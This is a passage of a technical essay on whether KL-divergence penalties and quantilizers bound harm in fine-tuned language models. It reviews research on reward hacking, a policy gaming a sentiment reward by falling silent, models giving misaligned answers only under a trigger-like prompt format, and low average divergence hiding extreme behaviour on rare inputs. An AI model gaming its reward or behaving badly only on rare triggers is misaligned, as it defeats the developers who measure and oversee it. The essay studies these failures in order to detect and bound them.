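The k1 estimator applies the definition of KL divergence to samples. It is noisy because many samples give negative values, although the true divergence can't be negative. The k3 estimator adds $r - 1$, which averages zero over the policy's outputs and makes every sample's value zero or positive. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, reaching a standard error of 10% takes 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3.

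But k3 can fail badly for a policy that has moved far from its reference. If the policy has almost stopped producing something that the reference often produces, $r$ is enormous in the rare samples where it appears. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and measured its divergence from the original at 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, k1 had a standard deviation of 0.16 nats, while k3 had a standard deviation of 2.54 and averaged 6.28, an error they attribute to numerical instability. The problem came from rare negative reviews, to which the original model assigned much higher probability than the trained model did.

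The k3 estimator underestimates a quantilizer's KL divergence, because its $r - 1$ term averages zero only if the policy can produce everything the reference can. With $q = 0.01$, every sample has $r = 0.01$, so k3 gives 3.6 nats every time. The error therefore doesn't show up as variance between samples. The k1 estimator gives the correct 4.6 nats from a single sample.

Amini and colleagues propose a better estimator. Both models give a probability for every possible next token, so we can calculate the exact divergence between their next-token distributions at each position in a sampled text. The estimate is the sum of these divergences along the text. It is unbiased and never negative, and its variance is never higher than k1's. In the film-review test, its standard deviation was 0.11 nats, compared with 0.16 for k1.

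All these methods need samples from the policy itself. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents one implementation of k3, states that the result no longer estimates either KL divergence if the tokens come from any other source. Even with samples from the policy, the estimate leaves out any behaviour too rare to appear in them.

An accurate estimator can also give the wrong penalty during training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) explains that changing a model's parameters changes both the density ratios and which outputs the model samples. If the developer adds the estimate directly to the training loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the ratios. For k1, that part averages to zero, so the penalty doesn't pull the model towards the reference. Subtracting k1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient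 on average. GRPO puts k3 in the loss. This setup trained stably in the paper's tests, but it doesn't follow the gradient of the intended divergence. A model trained with a stated $\beta$ may therefore not be close to the tilted policy for that $\beta$, so we have to measure its divergence after training.

### Per-token and whole-response values

The divergence for a whole response equals the sum of the next-token divergences along the response, averaged over the policy's own responses. A negligible per-token average can therefore add up to a large total. In the earlier example of a policy that gets heads 60% of the time from coins that are fair under the base model, each flip adds only 0.02 nats. A response of 100 flips has a divergence of 2.0 nats (2.9 bits), and one of 1,000 flips has 20 nats (29 bits), the same as a quantilizer that keeps only the top one in 560 million responses.

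The per-token average can fall while the total rises. If training lengthens responses from 200 tokens to 1,000 and the average drops from 0.02 to 0.01 nats per token, the whole-response divergence grows from 4 nats to 10. When the score applies to whole responses, the formulas for quantilizers and best-of-n and the limit on average score all require the whole-response divergence. Using 0.01 nats in $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ gives a limit on the gain of 0.14 standard deviations, when the correct limit is 4.5.

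## Does a small KL divergence limit harm as a quantilizer does?

Developers who penalize KL divergence during training often hope that a policy close to its reference will do little more harm than the reference does. Taylor proved a guarantee of this kind for quantilizers. A small KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee, because it limits only the average log density ratio.

### Taylor's bound

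Let $c(y)$ be the harm that an output $y$ does, which the scoring function may leave out completely. Assume only that $c$ is never negative. Since a quantilizer's density ratio is at most $1/q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

The bound holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is. If the reference model deletes a user's files once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does so at most once in 10,000, even if the person who wrote the score never thought about files. The worst case occurs when all the harmful outputs are in the top fraction $q$, because each becomes $1/q$ times as likely.

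Best-of-$n$ has a similar guarantee. It picks one of $n$ draws from the reference, so no output becomes more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference, and the expected harm is at most $n$ times the reference's.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the quantilizer's guarantee has a higher expected score. The guarantee is that the policy's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference's for *every* non-negative cost function. For any output, one of those functions gives that output a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, so the policy can't make any output more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does. To get the highest expected score under these caps, we give each output its maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until the probabilities sum to one, which gives the quantilizer.

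### When the guarantee is worth little

Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* examines the assumptions. It splits the true value of an action into an explicit reward $U$, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward $I$, which the designer left out. It assumes that the reference loses at most $k$ on average through $I$, because people may forget some possible failures when they write a reward function, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

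If $I$ is never positive, a quantilizer's true value is at least its expected $U$ minus $k/q$. Suppose the reference's scores are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and $k = 1$. Copying the reference guarantees 49 points. A quantilizer with $q = 0.18$ guarantees 59, which is about the highest guarantee any $q$ gives. With $q = 0.01$, the guarantee falls to −23 because the hidden loss could be as large as 100 points.

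Other assumptions about $I$ favour other policies. If no action can lose more than a fixed amount, maximizing $U$ may have the best guarantee. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, the reference distribution may have an acceptable average only because the good and bad effects cancel. A quantilizer could then keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones, so only exact imitation has a guarantee. Carey thinks the second case describes fully general, autonomous tasks, which can have far-reaching side effects.

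The guarantee also needs an acceptably safe reference. Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers using as the reference a language model prompted to write as a good and capable person. The model might occasionally write as a deceptive AI posing as such a person. Those outputs would be rare, but they could score very well, and a smaller $q$ would make them more common. It would also take more computation. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that search for the best action, not safer than the model they sample from.

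Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee requires a limit on hidden harm, and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The theorem needs only the average hidden harm under the reference distribution to be finite. But an action that occurs once in a billion draws from the reference could account for most of that average without appearing in anyone's samples.

Taylor warns, and MIRI repeats, that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing two actions separately with $q = 1/8$ can make a particular pair 64 times as likely, while choosing them together with the same $q$ can make it at most 8 times as likely. A language model that quantilized each token with $q = 1/2$ could make a 200-token reply $2^{200}$ times as likely. The $1/q$ bound still holds over repeated choices if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each choice, but the harm may not add up this way. In one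 of Taylor's examples, a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and another computer records the choices as bits and runs them as a program after a million minutes. The trades could encode a dangerous AI even though each one is ordinary.

### A rare action adds almost nothing to the divergence

Even a huge density ratio adds little to the KL divergence if the policy rarely produces the output. Suppose the reference takes a harmful action with probability $10^{-9}$. A policy takes it with probability 0.01 and otherwise behaves like the reference. Its divergence is

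$$0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}} + 0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}} \approx 0.161 - 0.010 = 0.151 \text{ nats}.$$

A quantilizer with the same divergence has $q = 0.86$, so it multiplies expected harm by at most 1.16, whereas the policy multiplies the expected harm from this action by ten million.

Training could produce such a policy. It is the exact optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ if the harmful action scores 1.61 points higher than all other outputs, which tie.

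A small divergence limits how often a policy takes a rare action, but the limit falls very slowly as the action gets rarer. At 0.151 nats, a policy can take an action at most 1% of the time if its reference probability is $10^{-9}$, and at most 0.43% if it is $10^{-18}$. At 10 nats, the limit for the $10^{-9}$ action is 52%, compared with 0.002% for a quantilizer with the same divergence. A finite divergence rules out only the actions that the reference never takes.

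### When the proxy reward has a heavy tail

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a policy on the scores of a reward model, usually with a KL penalty to keep the policy where those scores are accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility and $X$ is the error. In their model, whether the penalty can do its job depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its tail fraction eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

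If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has an average reward above any given target and a KL divergence below any given positive limit. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for a fixed $c$, and leaves relative probabilities unchanged on each side of $t$. Outputs above $t$ then add about $c$ or more to the average. The divergence is at most about $(c/t)\ln(1/p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the reference's probability of scoring above $t$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ rises.

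If we raise the probability to slightly more than $c/t$, the average reward grows without limit as the divergence vanishes. For example, suppose the reference scores above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and the policy scores above $t$ with probability $t^{-0.8}$:

| Threshold t | Policy's probability of exceeding it | Gain in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 6.0 | 0.057 |
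| 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.00047 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000063% | 95 | 0.0000028 |

In their second theorem, Kwa and colleagues prove that if a quantity is light-tailed, a vanishing divergence leaves its average almost unchanged. So if true utility $V$ is light-tailed and the error gives the reward $U$ a heavy tail, the reward can rise without limit while true utility stays at the reference's level. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, optimization here only fails to improve true utility and doesn't push it below the reference's level.

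The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. It proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a heavy-tailed reward, the penalized objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow during training, which might also raise true utility.

Light-tailed errors are much less damaging if they are independent of true utility. The optimal policy weights the reference distribution by $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. When $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$. The policy therefore achieves the same true utility as if it had optimized $V$ directly, provided that the averages of these exponentials are finite. If $V$ also has no upper limit, true utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

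Quantilizers have the same problem. Kwa and colleagues also studied quantilizers that sample until the proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true utility falls back to the reference's level as the threshold rises, so the quantilizer stops being useful even though Taylor's bound still holds.

To find out which case applies in practice, they measured the reward tails of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. On 30,000 strings of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards also looked normally distributed, but it was unclear whether Starling's were.

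Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Spreading that 1% over a family of similar sequences would reduce the divergence, so the search doesn't rule out a better exploit. Still, these results suggest that the errors were light-tailed in these two models.

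The independence assumption looks less safe. Gao and colleagues had found that true reward eventually falls as optimization continues, which independent, light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that high-error outputs tend to have features that people dislike. Even errors that average zero at every level of true utility can cause trouble. Suppose true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Errors have a standard deviation of 2 when true utility is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The highest proxy rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so true utility levels off, however high we set the threshold. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but the best of the mediocre outputs need the smallest errors, so the limit is 1.)

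Using a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. It also limits expected harm, as Taylor's bound does, because if rewards span a range $R$, the ideal policy never makes an output more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference model. For QRPO, which replaces rewards with quantiles, the maximum is close to $1/\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ its ideal policy has nearly the same bound as a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$. But bounding the reward can discard information that matters. For example, Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent would ignore huge gains and losses if its designer clipped its profits.

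### When the reference is only an imitation

The reference usually imitates people, but it may give some probability to things people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how a policy can exploit this.

Suppose people never take a certain action, but their imitator takes it one time in a thousand. The divergence of people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, and training reduces the divergence in this direction. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from people.

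Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to shorter programs. If something unprecedented happens that a short program can recognize, then from that point on some policy can achieve almost the highest possible reward while diverging only slightly from the imitator over its entire lifetime. The divergence is at most the number of bits needed to describe the event, the reward function and a target level of reward, plus a constant for the search procedure.

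This is because, for any hypothesis about people, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until the event, then predicts reward-maximizing behaviour. If this adds $\Delta$ bits to the program, the second hypothesis starts with $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. The event has never happened, so both hypotheses have fitted the data equally well and the ratio of their weights hasn't changed. The imitator therefore still gives some probability to a sudden switch to reward maximization, and a policy that makes the switch adds at most about $\Delta$ bits to its KL divergence from the imitator.

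More data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they compare the simplest event that was new to you in the last month with the simplest that was new to you in your second month of life.

A quantilizer with $q = 2^{-\Delta}$ could make the same switch, so the theorem applies to quantilizers too. With a smaller budget, though, the two limits differ enormously. If the imitator makes the switch with probability $2^{-100}$, a policy with a 10-bit KL budget can make it about 10% of the time, while a quantilizer with a 10-bit divergence can make it with probability at most $2^{-90}$.

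No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, with the Mixtral base model playing the student. The reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. They designed the policy so that its total KL divergence from the base model could not exceed a cap of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

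The policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. Once both sides were silent, the base model itself predicted more silence, so the policy used most of its KL budget in the first few replies and very little after that. In pairwise comparisons of conversations, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time.

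A quantilizer with 10 nats of divergence makes no outcome more than about 22,000 times as likely as the reference distribution does. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps silently ignoring a student, so they think the policy had diverged much further from people than from the base model, though they didn't measure this. In longer conversations with the same total divergence budget, silence was at least as common, even though the average divergence per token was lower.

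One proposal is to replace the reference with a pessimistic imitator. It keeps the most plausible hypotheses about how people act and gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If people never take an action under one of these hypotheses, the imitator gives that action zero probability. The probabilities then sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

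If the hypotheses kept by the pessimistic imitator include the true description of people, the imitator never overestimates the probability that people would take an action. A policy's divergence from people is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a KL limit measured from the imitator also holds for people. But choosing an action that people take one time in a billion still adds little to the divergence. The method is also intractable to compute exactly, and the resulting agent might ask for help very often, although its requests provably become rare over time.

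### Penalties that react to large ratios

Since a logarithm makes huge density ratios look small, an obvious response is to penalize the ratio itself. The *chi-squared divergence* is the policy's average density ratio minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] - 1.$$

The chi-squared divergence from the reference distribution is about 100,000 for the policy that takes the one-in-a-billion action 1% of the time, compared with 0.16 for the quantilizer with the same KL divergence.

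The table compares four limits, each set to the value it takes for a quantilizer with $q = 0.86$. Total variation distance is the amount of probability that the policy moves from some outputs to others.

| Quantity limited | Most probability for a $10^{-9}$ action | Most probability for a $10^{-18}$ action | Needed to bound expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio, 1.16 | $1.16 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.16 \times 10^{-18}$ | Finite average cost under the reference |
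| Chi-squared divergence, 0.163 | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | Finite variance of cost under the reference |
| KL divergence, 0.151 nats | 0.01 | 0.0043 | Light-tailed cost under the reference |
| Total variation distance, 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | A maximum possible cost |

Total variation is the weakest limit, since it lets a policy take an action that the reference never takes. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy maximizing reward under this limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the proxy. The strictest limit caps the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, and the optimal policy under that cap is a quantilizer. But sampling a trained model can't verify the cap, because the output with the largest ratio may not appear in the sample.

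Chi-squared divergence lies between these extremes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues for penalizing it. The paper defines a proxy as a reward that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under a base policy, which serves as the reference. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a proxy for short commutes when ordinary drivers are on the road. The paper defines *reward hacking* as optimizing the proxy in a way that leads to a lower true reward than the base policy's.

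They prove that the proxy gain minus a suitable penalty provides a lower bound on the gain in true reward. We can derive a bound of this kind by splitting the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a part uncorrelated with it. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference, the uncorrelated part has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a policy can raise its average by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. The rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward, so

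$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

A quantilizer has $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$. If $r = 0.8$ and proxy rewards are normally distributed, a quantilizer with $q = 0.3$ gains at least 0.30 standard deviations of true reward. At $q = 0.1$, the bound no longer guarantees any gain.

The bound doesn't assume that the errors are independent or light-tailed, but it does require the correlation $r$. A disaster that the reference causes once in a billion tries can dominate the variance of the true reward, but a few thousand samples used to estimate $r$ will almost certainly not include one.

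Laidlaw and colleagues also change which distributions they compare. They penalize the difference in *occupancy measure*, the distribution of situations and actions that a policy encounters, because a penalty on actions alone can overlook a small change that leads to very different situations later. In simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF, this penalty prevented reward hacking better than a penalty on actions. Chi-squared penalties were also less sensitive than KL penalties to the chosen penalty strength, and often led to a higher true reward. But Kwa and colleagues' theorem also applies to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so changing the distributions alone isn't enough to limit harm.

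Chi-squared divergence can also bound a reward model's error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses it to show how a reward model that is accurate on its training data can become less accurate as the policy moves away from that data. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average error on the policy's outputs is at most $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ times the root-mean-square error on the training data. With $\chi^2 = 99$ and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the training data, the average error on the policy's outputs could be as high as 1.

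A different response is to make the reward more accurate on the outputs that the policy is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward in terms of the reward's error on the outputs that people have labelled and a coverage factor. The coverage factor can grow without limit when training leads to outputs that the labelled data hardly includes. More labels already reduce the error, so the paper concentrates on choosing which outputs to label to keep the coverage factor small.

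### Some optimization can beat both none and too much

KL penalties can still be useful despite these counterexamples. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that KL-limited optimization can do better than no optimization, even in settings where full optimization is catastrophic. They call this Goldilocks' Law.

They first give conditions under which full optimization is catastrophic. In their setting, a capable agent knows its environment and maximizes a proxy that contains only limited information about the true reward. Its performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold no higher than what a policy with no information about the environment or the reward could achieve. Their lower bound on the information needed to avoid catastrophe grows as safe outcomes become rarer and as any particular outcome becomes harder to attain.

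The size of this bound depends on the numbers we assume. If the safety threshold is 0.5, optimizing an arbitrary reward achieves about 0.001, and the agent can attain any given outcome in at most one environment in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have in mind terabytes of information for each safe outcome, and millions or billions of such outcomes. The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent or, in a second version, that outcomes fall into groups with independent rewards. Human preferences are probably more regular than that, which would make them easier to specify.

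Goldilocks' Law starts from a reference that picks at random among the best uninformed policies, and tilts it towards policies with a high proxy reward. The strength of the tilt is $\lambda$, which is $1/\beta$ in the usual KL penalty. The theorem shows that some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$ give a higher expected true reward than the best uninformed policy, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain. The only condition is that the policies in the reference sometimes differ in true value.

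The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying the true reward by a very small positive constant and adding random noise. At $\lambda = 0$, true value rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy value and true value under the reference. The noise averages out, leaving a small positive covariance, so a sufficiently small amount of optimization must increase true value.

The theorem doesn't show that every proxy works or how large $\lambda$ can safely be. Its reference is an uninformed policy, not a language model. Such a policy might be a robot with a randomly initialized network, which falls over and does no harm because it can't do anything else. The covariance argument also applies to language models, as long as the proxy is positively correlated with true value under the base model.

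We can see the effect by adding one rare exploit to an otherwise good proxy. Suppose the proxy scores of ordinary outputs follow a standard normal distribution, and their true value averages half of their score. With probability $10^{-9}$, the reference produces an exploit that scores 10 and has a true value of −100. The last column shows a quantilizer with the same KL divergence as the tilted policy:

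| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Tilted policy's chance of the exploit | Tilted policy's true value | Quantilizer's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0000001% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001% | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.05% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6% | −5.2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 20.5 | 99% | −99 | −83 |

At low divergences, the tilted policy achieves more true value than the quantilizer does at the same divergence. Between 1 and 3 nats, the tilted policy's true value collapses, while the quantilizer's keeps rising. The quantilizer's true value peaks at about 2.4, with $q$ near one in a million, and the quantilizer fails only when $q$ gets close to the exploit's probability. A developer who didn't know about the exploit wouldn't know where either peak was, and the proxy score would keep rising past both.

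## Can a low average divergence hide extreme behaviour on rare inputs?

A reported KL divergence is usually an average over a set of prompts, and often over the tokens of each response too. A policy can occasionally take a terrible action on a single prompt while adding almost nothing to its divergence. Averaging over prompts hides even more, because a policy can behave terribly every time it sees certain rare prompts and still have a low average divergence.

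Suppose a policy diverges from its reference by 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and matches it exactly on the rest. Its average divergence is 50/10,000 = 0.005 nats. A policy that diverged by 0.005 nats on every prompt would have the same average, but it couldn't change the probability of any kind of response by more than 5 percentage points. On its rare prompt, the first policy could always give an answer that the reference gives once in $5 \times 10^{21}$ tries.

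A low average limits how common prompts with extreme divergence are. Divergence is never negative, so if the average is 0.005 nats, at most one prompt in 10,000 can reach 50 nats. But the average doesn't limit how far the policy can diverge on those rare prompts. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no function of the average divergence can bound the largest next-token divergence. In the proof, two models differ by 1 nat after one particular stretch of text, which occurs with probability $p$, and are identical everywhere else. The average is $p$, which can be as small as we like, while the largest divergence stays at 1 nat.

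A test on 1,000 random prompts would miss the one-in-10,000 prompts 90% of the time and measure a divergence of exactly zero. If it included one such prompt, it would measure 0.05 nats, ten times the true average.

### Averaging over inputs

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Earlier work had shown that training on insecure code alone makes models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. It then gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the system prompt told it to write its answer as a Python string, a format that resembled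 the insecure-code data. For GPT-4.1, the figures were under 2.1% without that prompt and 31.2% with it.

If the original model gives such answers 0.1% of the time, then by the data-processing inequality, a model that gives them 22.3% of the time must diverge from it by at least 1.0 nats on those prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for a Python string, that minimum adds only 0.001 nats to the average.

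The choice of test prompts can therefore make the same model look close to its reference or far from it. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for training models to reason about safety. The trained model's divergence from its base model was high throughout the response on safety prompts, but very low on general prompts. The paper reasonably cites the low figure as a sign that training had little effect on general abilities, but that figure alone does not show how much the model changed on safety prompts.

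### Averaging over tokens

A long answer can depend on one token. Suppose that at one token in a 2,000-token answer, the reference model refuses to continue with probability 99.9%, while the trained model always continues. The divergence at that token is 6.9 nats. If the two models assign the same probabilities at every other token, the average is 0.0035 nats per token.

Safety training provided an early example of divergence concentrated in a few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5. The per-token KL divergence was much higher over the first few tokens of the answer than later. Because the chat models hadn't written these answers, the result shows that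 they continue a harmful answer much as the base models would once it has begun.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces this to the training signal. Once a reply opens with a refusal, a base model already tends to keep refusing, so it has little left to learn from the later tokens.

The decisive tokens needn't come first. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the model's aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the token that marks the decision, and then fell.

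Reinforcement learning on mathematics also changes a minority of tokens. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared two trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with the base model on AIME 2024. Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for one version and more than 98% for the other. The team then had the base model write the answers but substituted the first version's choices where the two models diverged most. Changing 7.8% of the tokens raised accuracy from 8% to over 44%, about the trained model's own level. When the trained model wrote the answers and the team substituted the base model's choices for about 10% of the tokens, accuracy fell to about 8%.

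The team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence that can't exceed about 0.69 nats. It is convenient for finding where two models differ, but its value is almost the same for a token with a KL divergence of 5 nats as for one with 50.

### Averaging over time

A long agent run can be unusual as a whole even when every step looks ordinary. Suppose the reference agent asks for an extra permission at 1% of its steps and the trained agent at 2%, independently at each step. The divergence is 0.004 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the total is 3.9 nats, and the trained agent asks for 20 extra permissions on average. The reference agent asks for 20 or more in only one run in 300. Over 10,000 steps, the total divergence is 39 nats. We should therefore report the total instead of the average per step, as with long responses.

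Small differences also weaken the guarantees behind common training methods. Reinforcement learning often uses text sampled from a slightly different copy of the policy, which introduces an error into the estimated improvement. Li and colleagues consider responses of 4,096 tokens, a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token, and rewards between 0 and 1. In this example, the classical bound on the error is 1,677. Their tightest bound, which uses more information about the divergence, is 4.1, still larger than the maximum reward.

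Changes to early tokens matter more because every later token depends on them. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore replaces the uniform limit on each token's divergence with one that depends on the token's position, and also limits the cumulative divergence.

### Estimating rare behaviour from ordinary samples

If we can say what the rare behaviour is, we can try to estimate its probability without waiting to see it. Wu and Hilton tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by drawing each token independently from one of eight kinds of text, such as Python code or Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction. They ran 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs.

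Their scoring rule penalized underestimates more heavily, by 6.7 points for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 points for one ten times too high. Importance sampling did best, but it has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Their best extrapolation method avoids this search. It splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so that $n$ real samples yield $n^2$ artificial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this method can be biased because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other, so the model might never produce some of the recombinations.

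Jones and colleagues worked with full-size models and forecast the probability of a dangerous answer on the riskiest prompt in a large deployment. For each test prompt, they measured the probability $p$ that the model gives a specified dangerous answer and converted it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The straight-line fit described earlier implies that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has $p = 10^{-6}$ and the riskiest of 1,000 has $p = 10^{-4}$, the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 is $p \approx 1.7\%$.

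They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Over all the tests, 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, although 72% of forecasts were within one. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

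The test prompts also came from the same source as the simulated deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Such errors can occur when a kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test set, because the line then describes only the other prompts.

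A different approach makes the failure common, measures it, and works backwards. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a base model and a version fine-tuned to fail less often. At each token, they sample from

$$p_\alpha \propto p_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

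Setting $\alpha = -1$ gives the fine-tuned model and $\alpha = 0$ gives the base model. Positive values continue past the base model in the direction opposite to the fine-tuning, which makes failures more frequent. In the main example, the models complete a program that compares two secret tokens, and a completion fails if the comparison's running time can leak information. Two thousand ordinary samples from either model typically contain no failures, but at $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples failed.

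They then compute how quickly each failing output's log probability changes with $\alpha$. Averaging this over the failures gives the slope of the log failure rate, which they use to extrapolate the failure rate back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. About 1,000 labelled samples were enough to estimate failure rates down to about $10^{-5}$, while direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

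The amplified model may fail in different ways from the original. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that mixes in an unsafe variant of the model. One commenter imagined a variant that had learned only the insult "numbskull". Mixing in more of it would never make "buffoon" more likely, so the forecast would miss that insult. Reichherzer and colleagues found that amplification doesn't always reproduce every form of failure in longer programs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly move the sampling budget to partial responses whose internal activations suggest that a failure is more likely.

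### Better summaries of divergence

Unlike all these methods, divergence doesn't require anyone to define the failure in advance, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, provided we report more than the mean.

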